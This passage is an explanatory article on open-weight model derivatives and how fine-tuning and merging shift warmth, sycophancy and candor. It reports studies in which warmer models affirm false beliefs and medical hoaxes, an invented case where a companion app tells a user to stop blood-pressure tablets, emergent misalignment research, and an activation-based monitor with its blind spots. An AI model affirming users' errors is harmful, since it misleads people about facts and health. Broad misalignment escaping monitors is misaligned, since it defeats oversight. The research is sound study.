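# Who answers for an open-weight model's behavior after others fine-tune it

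## What happens to an open-weight model after release, and which traits are at issue?

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. After release, other people retrain, blend and shrink these models and publish the results. Any of these steps can change how a model treats users, including how friendly it sounds, how readily it agrees and whether it will tell them they are wrong. Several unrelated people may have changed a model before it reaches a product, which makes it hard to say who should answer for its behavior there.

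People can use Claude, a closed model, only through an API, an online connection to a model that runs on someone else's servers (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*, lecture at Harvard). They never receive the weights, so its developer, Anthropic, can still correct or withdraw the model after release. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot recall downloaded copies and usually does not know what people are doing with them. Its remaining means of control is the license. DeepSeek's models and Qwen mostly come under permissive licenses, which let anyone modify, sell and redistribute them as long as the license notice stays attached. Meta's Llama 4 license adds a use policy and requires "Llama" in the name of any model made from it. Lambert says that such branding terms have largely not lasted, and that courts have yet to test many of these licenses.

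### How people change a model

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn what a user types into a reply. An 8-billion-parameter model has eight billion of them. Training sets these numbers, and anyone who changes them changes the model's behavior, sometimes in ways they didn't intend.

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across a large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Further training on example conversations and on ratings of the model's replies turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind people chat with. Much of a model's manner comes from this later training. The version the developer publishes is the original release, the baseline for any later changes.

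Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. It usually takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs around 130 gigabytes, far more than a home graphics card has.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on, called an adapter. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, the adapted version is W + BA, where B is d by r, A is r by k, and r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 16, the adapter has 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original's 16.8 million. Its maker can publish it as a separate small file or fold it into the model's weights.

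A merge is a new model that combines the weights of two or more others, usually without further training. The simplest method is a weighted average, λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' weights and λ sets the first model's share. This method needs no training data, but it requires models of the same shape and tends to work best when they descend from the same model.

Quantization, the most common form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks an 8-billion-parameter model from 16 gigabytes to about 4, small enough for a laptop. People who quantize a model want its behavior to stay the same, but rounding billions of numbers changes the model a little.

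A model made from another in one of these ways is a derivative, and the chain of parent models behind it is its lineage.

### How much reuse there is

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed download logs from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. The logs run from June 2020 to August 2025 and cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They also sampled 2,875 models from each week's most-downloaded lists and paid annotators to work out which model each had come from and how. The sampled models account for about half of all downloads.

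In that sample, supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on examples of the desired output, was the most common way of deriving a model, with 21% of downloads. Continued pretraining accounted for 16%, and models derived two or more times for 7%. The 7% is rough, because the paper's shares for second-round methods add up to more than that. It also covers image and speech models as well as language models. And a sample of popular models can reveal little about long chains of derivation among obscure ones, where a hobbyist's merge of someone else's merge would usually be found.

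Quantized models accounted for 12.2% of downloads in 2025, models with LoRA-style adaptation for 8.8%, and merges for 1.3%. Longpre and colleagues also describe a new layer of intermediaries. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, so many users never download the developer's own files.

Merges look marginal on these numbers, but downloads are a poor guide to how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand (2026) note in *The ATOM Report* that a large deployment can count as a single download if a company fetches the files once and serves its own copy.

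Most derivatives have very few users. According to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article on Hugging Face's summer report, 85.6% of the models on the platform had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of the repositories drew 99.2% of all downloads. A rule covering every upload would therefore apply mostly to models that hardly anyone uses.

In late 2026, people build on Qwen more than on any other model family. According to Constellation Research, the same summer report counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 more added each day, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the Qwen count had passed 170,000 by the end of November, on a platform with more than three million public models. Alibaba's own figure was over 300,000, in a statement that Fortune (2026) reported in August. The counts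 probably differ because they define derivatives differently and cover different places. Lambert and Brand, for example, include only models that have more than five downloads and whose uploader tagged the parent, and they exclude format conversions. On that stricter count, Qwen still had 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, and Llama had 11%.

The other main families are DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron, Mistral's models, and Meta's Llama and newer Muse. Amazon added Ergo on December 1. The best of these are not far behind closed models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the first closed model to reach the same score, and Ergo about six.

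Models of that rank are far too big to retrain at home, though, and most downloads are of much smaller ones. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters alone accounted for 33.8% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Most of the evidence on traits comes from experiments on small and mid-sized models. The results may transfer badly to the largest systems, but the models tested are close in size to the ones people download and modify.

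### The four parties

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, sets out the whole supply chain in its guidance for developers, from chip makers to end users. Four of the roles in Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* matter most for a model's traits:

- The developer trains and publishes the original release, as Meta did with Llama 3.
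- A fine-tuner is a third party that fine-tunes or merges a model and then publishes or uses the result. Vicuna, a version of Llama from the research group LMSYS, came about this way, and so did Meditron, a medical one.
- A host stores and distributes models. Hugging Face is the largest, and Civitai is another.
- A deployer puts a model into a product or service that people use.

The guidance uses "model provider" to mean the developer. In the EU's AI Act, "provider" is a legal term for the party that bears the main duties for a model or system, which can be someone other than the developer.

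One organization can fill several of these roles. Partnership on AI lists Meta both as the provider of Llama 3 and as an application developer, for its Meta AI chatbot. Hugging Face hosts other people's models and trains its own, called SmolLM. A start-up that fine-tunes Qwen and sells the resulting chatbot is both a fine-tuner and a deployer.

### Warmth, agreeableness, sycophancy and candor

A trait is a stable tendency in how a model behaves across many conversations. One gushing reply does not establish a trait; gushing in most conversations of a certain kind does. Four traits are easy to confuse, and a single message can separate them. Suppose someone writes that they are giving their grandmother's eulogy tomorrow, that it opens with her favorite fact, that you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, and that they need help cutting it to three minutes. (Nobody can see the wall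 from the Moon.)

| Trait | Meaning | A reply that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | The degree to which replies lead users to infer friendly intent | "I'm so sorry about your grandmother. Paste in what you have and we'll work through it together." |
| Agreeableness | Being cooperative and accommodating, which need not involve saying anything false | "Sure. Send me the draft and I'll get it to three minutes and keep your opening." |
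| Sycophancy | Telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth | "Yes, it's one of the few human structures you can see from up there. What a brilliant opening!" |
| Candor | Readiness to state unwelcome truths, correct the user and admit uncertainty | "The wall isn't visible from the Moon. Cut that line, or present it as something she used to say." |

The sycophantic reply also contains flattery, or undue praise, which is one form of sycophancy. The reply would still have been sycophantic without the compliment, because it confirmed the false fact.

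Real replies mix these. A model could offer condolences, mention that the wall isn't visible, and suggest opening with "she always told us you could see it," which is both warm and candid. So kindness does not have to make a reply less accurate, although researchers who trained models to be warmer found them more likely to endorse users' false beliefs.

The first two replies in the table are harder to classify as sycophantic or not, because they leave the user's mistake about the Moon uncorrected. Neither reply contains anything false, and the user did not ask about the Moon, but the user goes away still believing the mistake. Two careful graders could easily score the silence differently. The omission hardly matters in a eulogy, but it would matter a great deal if the passing remark had been about a drug dose. A test that looked only for false statements would miss it, which is a good reason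 to measure candor separately.

Traits differ from capabilities, which are what a model can do. To tell which one explains a wrong answer, one can ask the factual question on its own, without the grandmother or the eulogy. If the model then answers that the wall is not visible, it could have given the right answer before but went along with the user, which points to sycophancy. If it gets the neutral question wrong too, the problem is more likely ignorance.

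Traits also differ from refusal, which means declining to help with something harmful, such as building a weapon. The eulogy writer asked for nothing harmful, so a model that refuses every dangerous request could still confirm the false fact. Safety tests that count refusals therefore don't show whether a derivative flatters more than its original release. That requires measuring trait shift, the difference in a trait between the two on the same test.

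### Four senses of "answering for" a trait

Suppose a tester finds such a shift. Saying that someone "answers for" it could mean that they caused it, are to blame for it, owe other people disclosure of it, or owe compensation for the harm it does. A party often answers for something in one of these senses but not another. Say a mill's flour picks up traces of peanut, a baker makes bread with it, and a shop sells the bread to someone with an allergy. The mill caused the contamination, but it may not be to blame if no reasonable inspection would have found the fault behind it. If the shop hears of the problem, it owes its customers a warning even though it didn't cause the contamination. And a court may order the mill to pay compensation however careful it was, because product liability law in many countries does not require proof of fault.

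Each sense calls for different evidence. An experiment can settle whether a round of fine-tuning caused a model to flatter more by comparing the model before and after. Blame depends on what the fine-tuner could have foreseen and what checks they could have run, which may be very few for a teenager with one graphics card. Disclosure depends on what a party knows or could easily find out, and on who is relying on them. Compensation is a legal question, and the answer varies by country. An experiment that traces a change in behavior to one person's training data therefore doesn't settle blame, disclosure or compensation.

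### The companion-app case

The following case is invented, but each step in it is something people ordinarily do with open-weight models.

A lab publishes an 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on a hosting platform under a permissive license. A hobbyist finds the model stiff, so they train a LoRA adapter on a few thousand affectionate conversations, add it to the weights, and upload the result as a warmer version of the lab's model. A second person, who has never been in touch with the hobbyist, averages the warmer version with a role-play model that somebody trained from the same original release to stay in character, and uploads the merge to the same platform. A company downloads the merge once and builds it into a companion app, where users chat with an artificial friend.

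One evening, a user who has been low for weeks writes to the app that they feel alone. They add that at least their blood pressure has been normal for a month, so they must be cured and can stop taking their tablets. This belief is false, because normal readings on medication usually mean that the medication is working. The app replies tenderly that they are right, and the user stops taking the tablets.

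The lab, the hobbyist and the second person each published a model card, which describes a model's origin, uses, tests and limits. None of the cards includes a test for sycophancy. The company tried the merged model in conversation before launch and liked it, but did not compare it with the lab's model. Nobody has tried the user's message on the lab's original model, so nobody knows whether that model would have corrected the mistake. Of the four parties, the user has heard only of the company.

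## How does fine-tuning change warmth, sycophancy and candor?

Sometimes a fine-tuner wants to change a model's manner. The hobbyist in the companion-app case found the lab's model stiff and trained it on affectionate conversations, so the extra warmth was an intended trait shift. An unintended shift can accompany an intended one, for example if the warmer model also becomes more sycophantic, or it can result from training unrelated to manner, such as practice at math problems.

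Researchers have tested the link between warmth and sycophancy directly, by making models warmer and counting how often they agreed with false statements. Most of the evidence on training with unrelated material is about harmful behavior in general, and little of it measures flattery or candor. Nearly all of this evidence comes from controlled experiments, and few audits of public fine-tunes check for flattery.

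### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the most thorough test, reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*). They started with ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 donated ChatGPT conversations. They removed explicit material and sampled evenly from six kinds of exchange, including factual questions, requests for advice and refusals, which left 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. They then had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to sound warmer, with more empathy and validation and a more casual tone, and instructed it to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same.

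The team fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations. Four were open-weight: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 32B. The fifth, GPT-4o, is a closed model that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune on its own servers. The team trained small LoRA adapters for the open-weight models on two or three data-center graphics cards. The hobbyist also used an adapter and a few thousand examples, so the experiment is a reasonable guide to what one person can do to a model.

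The team trained the models for ten epochs, or complete passes through the training data. They measured warmth with a score based on GPT-2, a small older model. The score is higher when a reply is more likely to follow words like "My friend said" than words like "The stranger said." Human raters also found the fine-tuned models' replies warmer than the originals'. Scores rose steeply for two epochs and then leveled off, so the team compared each model at epoch 0, the original release, with its version at epoch 2.

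Both versions answered questions from four sets. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and MedQA consists of medical exam questions. The team reworded the MedQA questions to be about a relative. The fourth set, Disinfo, has 125 questions about conspiracy theories and similar falsehoods, and the team drew 500 questions from each of the other sets. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the team checked its grading against human judgments on 470 replies.

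The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the set. The warm versions did worse on all four, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. To estimate the overall effect while allowing for differences between models and question sets, the team fitted a logistic regression. If p is the chance of a wrong answer, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + 0.4266 × W

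where a depends on the model and the question set, and W is 1 for a warm model and 0 for an original. A coefficient of 0.4266 multiplies the odds of an error by about 1.53. A model that used to get 20% of its questions wrong would then get about 28% wrong. Over all the models and sets, the increase averaged 7.43 percentage points.

The team then asked the same questions with a sentence or two added, such as a wrong guess at the answer or a remark that the user was feeling down.

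| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.24 |
| Any remark about the user's relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| A remark that the stakes were high or low | 7.42 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Most of the emotional effect came from sadness; anger and happiness on their own made no significant difference. The user in the companion-app case felt low, raised a medical question and stated a false belief about it, which is close to the worst combination in the table. But an extra 12 errors per 100 answers is far from certainty, and the original model might have failed the same user.

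Only part of the 11-point increase in errors is sycophancy. Warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user expressed no opinion, so the user's false belief accounts for roughly the other 4. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, the university's press release (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), includes an example of each kind of error. Asked whether the Apollo Moon landings were authentic, a warm model replied that there were "lots of differing opinions". The user had not offered a view, so the model was wrong without being sycophantic. Another user asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina and said they thought he had. The warm model replied that many people believed this and that declassified documents supported it. The original models answered both questions correctly.

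Some of the medical errors are more worrying. The Oxford Internet Institute's online summary of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), describes how a warm model responded to the old hoax that coughing can stop a heart attack. The model called coughing an interesting response and said it was fascinating how it "can sometimes provide relief."

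The experiment tests only one part of candor, whether a model corrects a mistaken user. The team excluded replies in which a model declined to answer, including for lack of knowledge, except on the Disinfo questions, where declining counted as correct. The results therefore can't show whether warm models became less willing to admit that they didn't know something.

### What the controls rule out

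Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues checked several of them.

The warm models scored about the same as the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. This suggests that a general loss of ability doesn't explain their other errors. The exception was the smallest model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU, so some of its other errors may reflect lost ability. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals on AdvBench, a standard refusal test. A fine-tuner who ran only these tests would usually have concluded that the model was fine.

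Reply length explains very little of warmth's effect on errors. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

In the most informative control, the team had the same replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and fine-tuned three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. So fine-tuning on these conversations does not always make a model less accurate.

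It's less clear that warmth alone caused the damage, because the rewriting may have changed more than tone. The team told GPT-4o to preserve every fact, but checked only 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies. For example, a rewrite might turn "No, that won't work" into "I love that you're thinking about this, though it might be tricky." The warm version says nothing false, but it corrects the user less firmly. A few hundred changes like that could teach a model to soften its corrections. The cold control doesn't rule this out, because the cold rewrites may have made corrections firmer. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

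*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026) compared warm models with models trained on the same conversations without the warm rewriting. It traced much of the damage from ShareGPT fine-tuning to distribution shift, a mismatch between the new training data and what the model had learned from before. On that account, the warm rewriting caused only part of the decline.

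If the conversations themselves do harm, training cold models on them should have done harm too, and mostly it didn't. The short, direct replies in the cold style may have taught the models to answer plainly, which could have helped enough to hide the damage. Differences in the models or the training settings could also explain the results. I don't think the published results show which explanation is right, but the disagreement is about what caused the shift. In both studies the fine-tuned model did worse than the model it came from, and a user who gets a wrong answer is no better off if the choice of conversations caused it.

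The October study also found a trade-off with a different method, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for replies that score well. Rewarding empathy made models more empathetic but weakened their factual recall and their honesty about beliefs. Adapting the tone to the task did better on honesty and sycophancy, although no approach was best on every task. The loss of accuracy that comes with warmth can therefore vary.

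All five models in the *Nature* experiment date from 2024, and people now build on newer ones. Results from the 2024 models alone can't show whether newer models resist this effect better, because developers have had time to train against sycophancy, or whether the same kind of fine-tuning undoes that work. Ibrahim and colleagues note that their tests may overstate the everyday risk if people seldom combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question in one message. But the risk could be higher in real companion apps, which may train on far more intimate conversations than ShareGPT contains.

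A model can also become warmer without any training. When the team put the warmth instructions into a system prompt, the text a deployer gives a model before each conversation, similar errors appeared, though they were smaller and less consistent. A company can therefore produce some of this shift without modifying the model, so sycophancy in an app does not show that a fine-tuner caused it.

### Seven points or thirty

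The abstract of the *Nature* article reports error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models', a much larger increase than 7.43 points. The article does not explain the discrepancy, but the two figures probably describe different things. The 7.43-point figure is an average over five models and four sets of unmodified questions. The average increase was below 10 points on each set.

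Individual models did much worse under harder conditions. System prompts had weaker effects than fine-tuning, but even with them, Qwen did up to 14 points worse and the larger Llama up to 12 points worse when the user stated a false belief. The range most likely describes particular models in the conditions where their performance fell most. For a plain question to a typical model in the experiment, 7.43 is the better figure.

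Rocher and colleagues add to the confusion in the press release, which gives the range as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes." Percent and percentage points are different. If a model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong, 30 percent more mistakes means 26 wrong answers, while 30 more percentage points means 50. The relative increase in the article averaged 60.3% across the question sets, which is higher than the press release implies, because a few extra errors make a large relative difference on sets where a model had made few to begin with.

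The claim that warm models are about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief also refers to a relative increase. A rise of 11 percentage points from a base rate of about 27% would produce that increase.

### Agreeable personas

It is possible to be agreeable without saying anything false, but language models might still tend to combine agreeableness with sycophancy because the two often appear together in the text they learn from.

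*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, by giving them personas in the system prompt without changing their weights. The researchers wrote 275 personas of 50 to 100 words each, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model was given one persona at a time and filled in a 40-item personality questionnaire about the character, with questions on trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. The researchers used the model's answers to give the persona an agreeableness score.

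Next, every model in every persona responded to 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and asked the model to agree. A keyword-matching program scored each reply 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement. The persona's sycophancy rate was its average score over all the prompts.

In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more often. Among these, the correlation ranged from 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B, with 1 being a perfect correlation. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b it was −0.48, and the more agreeable personas agreed slightly less. Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B also had negative correlations. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, agreed with everything in every persona, so no correlation could be calculated.

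Shah and colleagues report in their abstract an effect size of up to 2.33 standard deviations between the more and less agreeable halves of the personas, and they attribute that figure to SmolLM3 3B. However, their results table lists 0.46 for that model and a maximum of 1.28, for OLMo 3 7B. The lower figures are consistent with the rest of the paper, and 1.28 is still a large effect.

However, even the friendliest personas made Llama 3.1 8B agree with users less than it did as a plain assistant. Its sycophancy rate was 0.36 without a persona and averaged 0.05 with one, and 99.3% of its personas were below the ordinary rate. All nine models with a positive correlation showed this drop on average. Shah and colleagues suggest that a persona anchors the model's behavior. Another possible reason is that a character with a job and a history has more opinions of its own than a plain assistant does.

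In most of these models, an agreeable persona is more sycophantic than a disagreeable one but less sycophantic than the model with no persona. So knowing that a persona is agreeable doesn't tell you whether the model has become more sycophantic than it was before.

The prompts used by Shah and colleagues covered ethics, politics and personal choices, where there is often no fact to be wrong about. If a user says that cities are nicer than the countryside and the model agrees, it hasn't said anything false. Some of what the study counts as sycophancy is therefore ordinary agreeableness by the definitions used here, which would make agreeableness and sycophancy look more closely linked than they are. And because prompting doesn't change a model's weights, the study can't show what fine-tuning a model to be agreeable would do.

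Fine-tuners can also try to reduce sycophancy directly. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to be less sycophantic and tested it on 100 questions during training. Its sycophancy rate was 31% after a fifth of an epoch and 23% after two fifths. The rate then rose to as much as 34%, and the model's accuracy on the first of two prompts dropped from 73% to 59%. The researchers kept the early version. Some of that movement may be noise, since the test had only 100 questions, but a fine-tuner who published the last version without testing it could have released a more sycophantic model than the earlier one.

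### Side effects of unrelated training

Concern about unintended changes from fine-tuning began with safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that training on ordinary, harmless examples could weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests. The person doing the training may not intend this, and may not notice it because the model can still do well at the task they trained it for.

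Ibrahim and colleagues found no such weakening in their warm models. That doesn't contradict the earlier result, because they took care to avoid the problem by including refusals among the six kinds of exchange they sampled for training. A hobbyist who trains only on affectionate chat would have no refusals in the data unless they added some.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on code with deliberate security holes, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. "Emergent misalignment" is now the name for this pattern, in which narrow training leads to broad misbehavior. The finding raised the possibility that a fine-tuner working on one skill could change a model's whole character.

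Later work has reproduced the pattern in smaller open-weight models, although some kinds of training data produce it much more readily than others. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, using 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. They measured misalignment with Betley and colleagues' 72 open-ended prompts, which include "I feel bored" and an offer to grant the model a wish. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 100, and an answer below 30 counted as misaligned.

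After fine-tuning on insecure code, only 4% of Llama's answers were misaligned, below the 6% that Nghiem and colleagues treat as dangerous. After fine-tuning on professional advice that sounded plausible but was subtly wrong, the figure was 29.2%. Number sequences with sinister associations, another kind of data from Betley and colleagues' work, produced no broad misalignment in any of the four models. For small models and light training, subtly wrong advice looks more dangerous than insecure code.

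One experiment separated the effect of the examples' content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. It used 1,000 prompts about extreme sports with two sets of replies, one endorsing reckless behavior and one careful about safety. After training on the reckless replies, Mistral gave misaligned answers 26.4% of the time, Llama 22.2%, Gemma 21.7% and Qwen 7.4%. After training on the careful replies, Qwen did so 0.5% of the time and the other three never did. The prompts and the amount of training were the same, so the replies must have made the difference. This should reassure people who fine-tune on decent material, at least about broad misalignment.

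The 6% line doesn't perfectly separate harmful from harmless data, though. Nine of Mistral's checkpoints (copies saved during training) crossed it while the model was training on grade-school math. With 72 prompts, five bad answers are enough to cross it, so I wouldn't give that result much weight.

None of these experiments tested whether the models became more flattering. A model that urges people toward reckless stunts has clearly changed, but its tone could be rude or charming.

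### Tracking traits inside the model

Testing behavior at every stage of training is slow because the model has to write dozens of replies and a second model has to grade them. Nghiem and colleagues instead tried to detect misalignment from a model's internal activity. As a model reads a message, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which later layers use to work out the reply. In Llama 3 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Earlier research found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of possible activations, so moving the activations along one of these directions makes the model's output more honest, for example, or more sycophantic.

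The method starts by finding such a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), sycophancy and confidence. For every trait, the researchers wrote five system prompts telling the model to display it and five telling it to do the opposite. They combined each prompt with 30 questions and recorded the activations in one layer. That gave 150 lists of numbers for the trait and 150 against it. The trait's direction d is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

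d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

Here h⁺ is the average with the trait, h⁻ is the average without it, and ‖·‖ means length. The researchers do this once, on the model before fine-tuning.

During fine-tuning, they stop every ten steps and run 115 neutral prompts through the model. If h₀ is the average activation before training and hₖ the average at checkpoint k, then the model's movement along a trait's direction is

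Δs = (hₖ · d − h₀ · d) / ‖h₀‖

The dot stands for projection, which measures how far a point lies along a direction. Dividing by the length of h₀ makes models comparable, because some produce much larger activations than others. Suppose a toy model had only two activations, which moved from (3, 4) to (2.5, 4), and its honesty direction was (1, 0). Its projection would fall from 3 to 2.5. Since (3, 4) has length 5, Δs would be −0.5/5 = −0.1, a move away from honesty by a tenth of the original length.

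Doing this for all seven traits gives seven numbers per checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues collected these numbers at the end of 48 training runs, which covered four models, four datasets and three repetitions. They then used principal component analysis to find the line along which the results varied most. That line accounted for 78.6% of the variance. As models moved along it during training, they became less harmless, helpful and honest, and more power-seeking and confident. Sycophancy and corrigibility contributed least to this line.

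The 78.6% overstates the pattern because the seven directions already overlap, as honesty and harmlessness do. Even movements in random directions therefore tend to line up once the analysis reduces them to these seven numbers. In the paper's simulations, random movements of the same sizes produced 54.5% or less in 95% of cases. The pattern is real, but over half of the figure could come from the choice of traits.

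For each language model, the team trained a separate statistical model that uses the seven numbers to predict the rate of misaligned answers. An alarm sounds when the prediction exceeds 6%. They tested the alarm on 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous, from three datasets not used to build it. It missed four of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). But it rarely gave advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it sounded before the change in behavior four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times, and afterward four times.

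These error rates hold only under conditions close to the experiment's. When GPT-4.1 reworded the prompts behind the trait directions, the share of missed checkpoints rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. An alarm set up on LoRA runs missed 21.7% when applied to full fine-tuning. The examples of dangerous training used to set up the alarm also mattered. When the researchers left out all the advice datasets and the reckless sports stories, the alarm missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs, including all of them in three of the four models.

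The team also trained the four models for longer on harmless data, which is closer to what most fine-tuners do. They used 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. Misaligned answers stayed below 6% throughout, but the models moved so far along the main line that an alarm based on distance alone would have wrongly flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. It seems that a model's internals can shift a good deal without making its answers broadly harmful.

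An earlier version of the paper breaks down the movement from the long run on Alpaca by trait. Helpfulness moved most in all four models. The sycophancy direction moved by an average of about 2% of the original activation length in Qwen, 3% in Mistral, 5% in Llama and 12% in Gemma. These distances have no sign, so they could mean more sycophancy or less. They also describe activations on neutral prompts. Testing whether the models gave in more easily to mistaken users would require giving them messages from such users and reading the replies.

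The monitor predicts broad misalignment, so it cannot replace that test. Nghiem and colleagues caution that its seven directions help with detection and are not separate tests of each trait's behavior. Sycophancy was the most dispensable direction, ranking at or near the bottom in importance for every model. A monitor that used only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made exactly as many mistakes as the full version. They also checked the monitor against a second test of 140 prompts, 20 of which concerned sycophancy, and it tracked the overall score well. But the other six traits made up most of that score, so the agreement is little evidence of how well the monitor tracks sycophancy.

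Warmth was no better as a warning sign. In the earlier version of the paper, the team replaced the seven traits with others less closely tied to safety, including warmth, humor and formality, and the alarm then missed about a third of the dangerous checkpoints. Increased warmth and broad misalignment are mostly different problems. If the hobbyist had run this monitor while training the affectionate adapter, it probably wouldn't have raised an alarm, because a tender reply to "I feel bored" is not harmful. The same would be true if the model had also stopped correcting people about their blood pressure tablets.

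## What happens to traits when models are merged, copied and shared?

The second person in the companion-app case averaged two existing models and ran no training, so a monitor that checks a model during training would have had nothing to check. The merged model also has no training data of its own that someone could later search to find out why it flatters people.

Whether a trait survives a merge depends on how the changes to the two models combine. Researchers have measured this for personality, honesty and refusals, mostly in models they trained themselves. Others have tested models that strangers published, which better reflects what people download, but those tests covered toxic language and help with harmful requests.

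### Adding and subtracting weights

Many merging methods build on task arithmetic, which treats a round of fine-tuning as a change that people can copy from one model to another. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the original release and θ_w for those of the warm version, the change that made the model warm is

φ = θ_w − θ₀

Researchers call φ a task vector. To make another model θ warmer, one scales φ and adds it:

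θ′ = θ + αφ

Setting α to 1 adds the whole change to the other model, setting it to 0.5 adds half, and a negative α subtracts the change. A LoRA adapter is already a difference of this kind, so anyone who downloads one can scale it before adding it to a model.

Suppose a toy model has only three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
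| Warm version | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Warm version minus original | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Role-play version | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Role-play version minus original | 0 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Role-play version plus half the warm change | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| Average of the warm and role-play versions | 0.55 | −0.05 | 1.00 |

The last row shows the second person's merge. Averaging two versions of the same model gives the original plus half of each change, so the merge has half the hobbyist's change in its weights, but it isn't necessarily half as warm. In the third weight, the two changes are equal and opposite, so they cancel and leave the original value. If that weight mattered a lot for warmth, the merge would lose more than half the warmth.

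When models are merged, their weight changes can conflict, which is called interference. Two common methods try to reduce it. TIES-Merging drops the smallest changes, picks one direction for each weight and keeps only the changes in that direction. DARE deletes a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes half of them, for example, it doubles the others. Because DARE's deletions are random, two people who use it to merge the same models with the same settings can get slightly different results.

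Averaging works at all because the parents share a starting point. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound on the damage. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the parents' losses, meaning how badly each predicts, then

loss of the average ≤ ½(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) + (c/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where c limits how sharply the loss curves and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the parents' weights. Two fine-tunes of one model usually stay close together, so the last term is small. Models that different labs trained from scratch can be far apart even if they behave identically, because the same internal units can sit in a different order. Averaging them would blend units that do unrelated jobs.

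The bound only concerns prediction loss. A merge could satisfy it and still have a different manner from both parents.

### Turning agreeableness up and down

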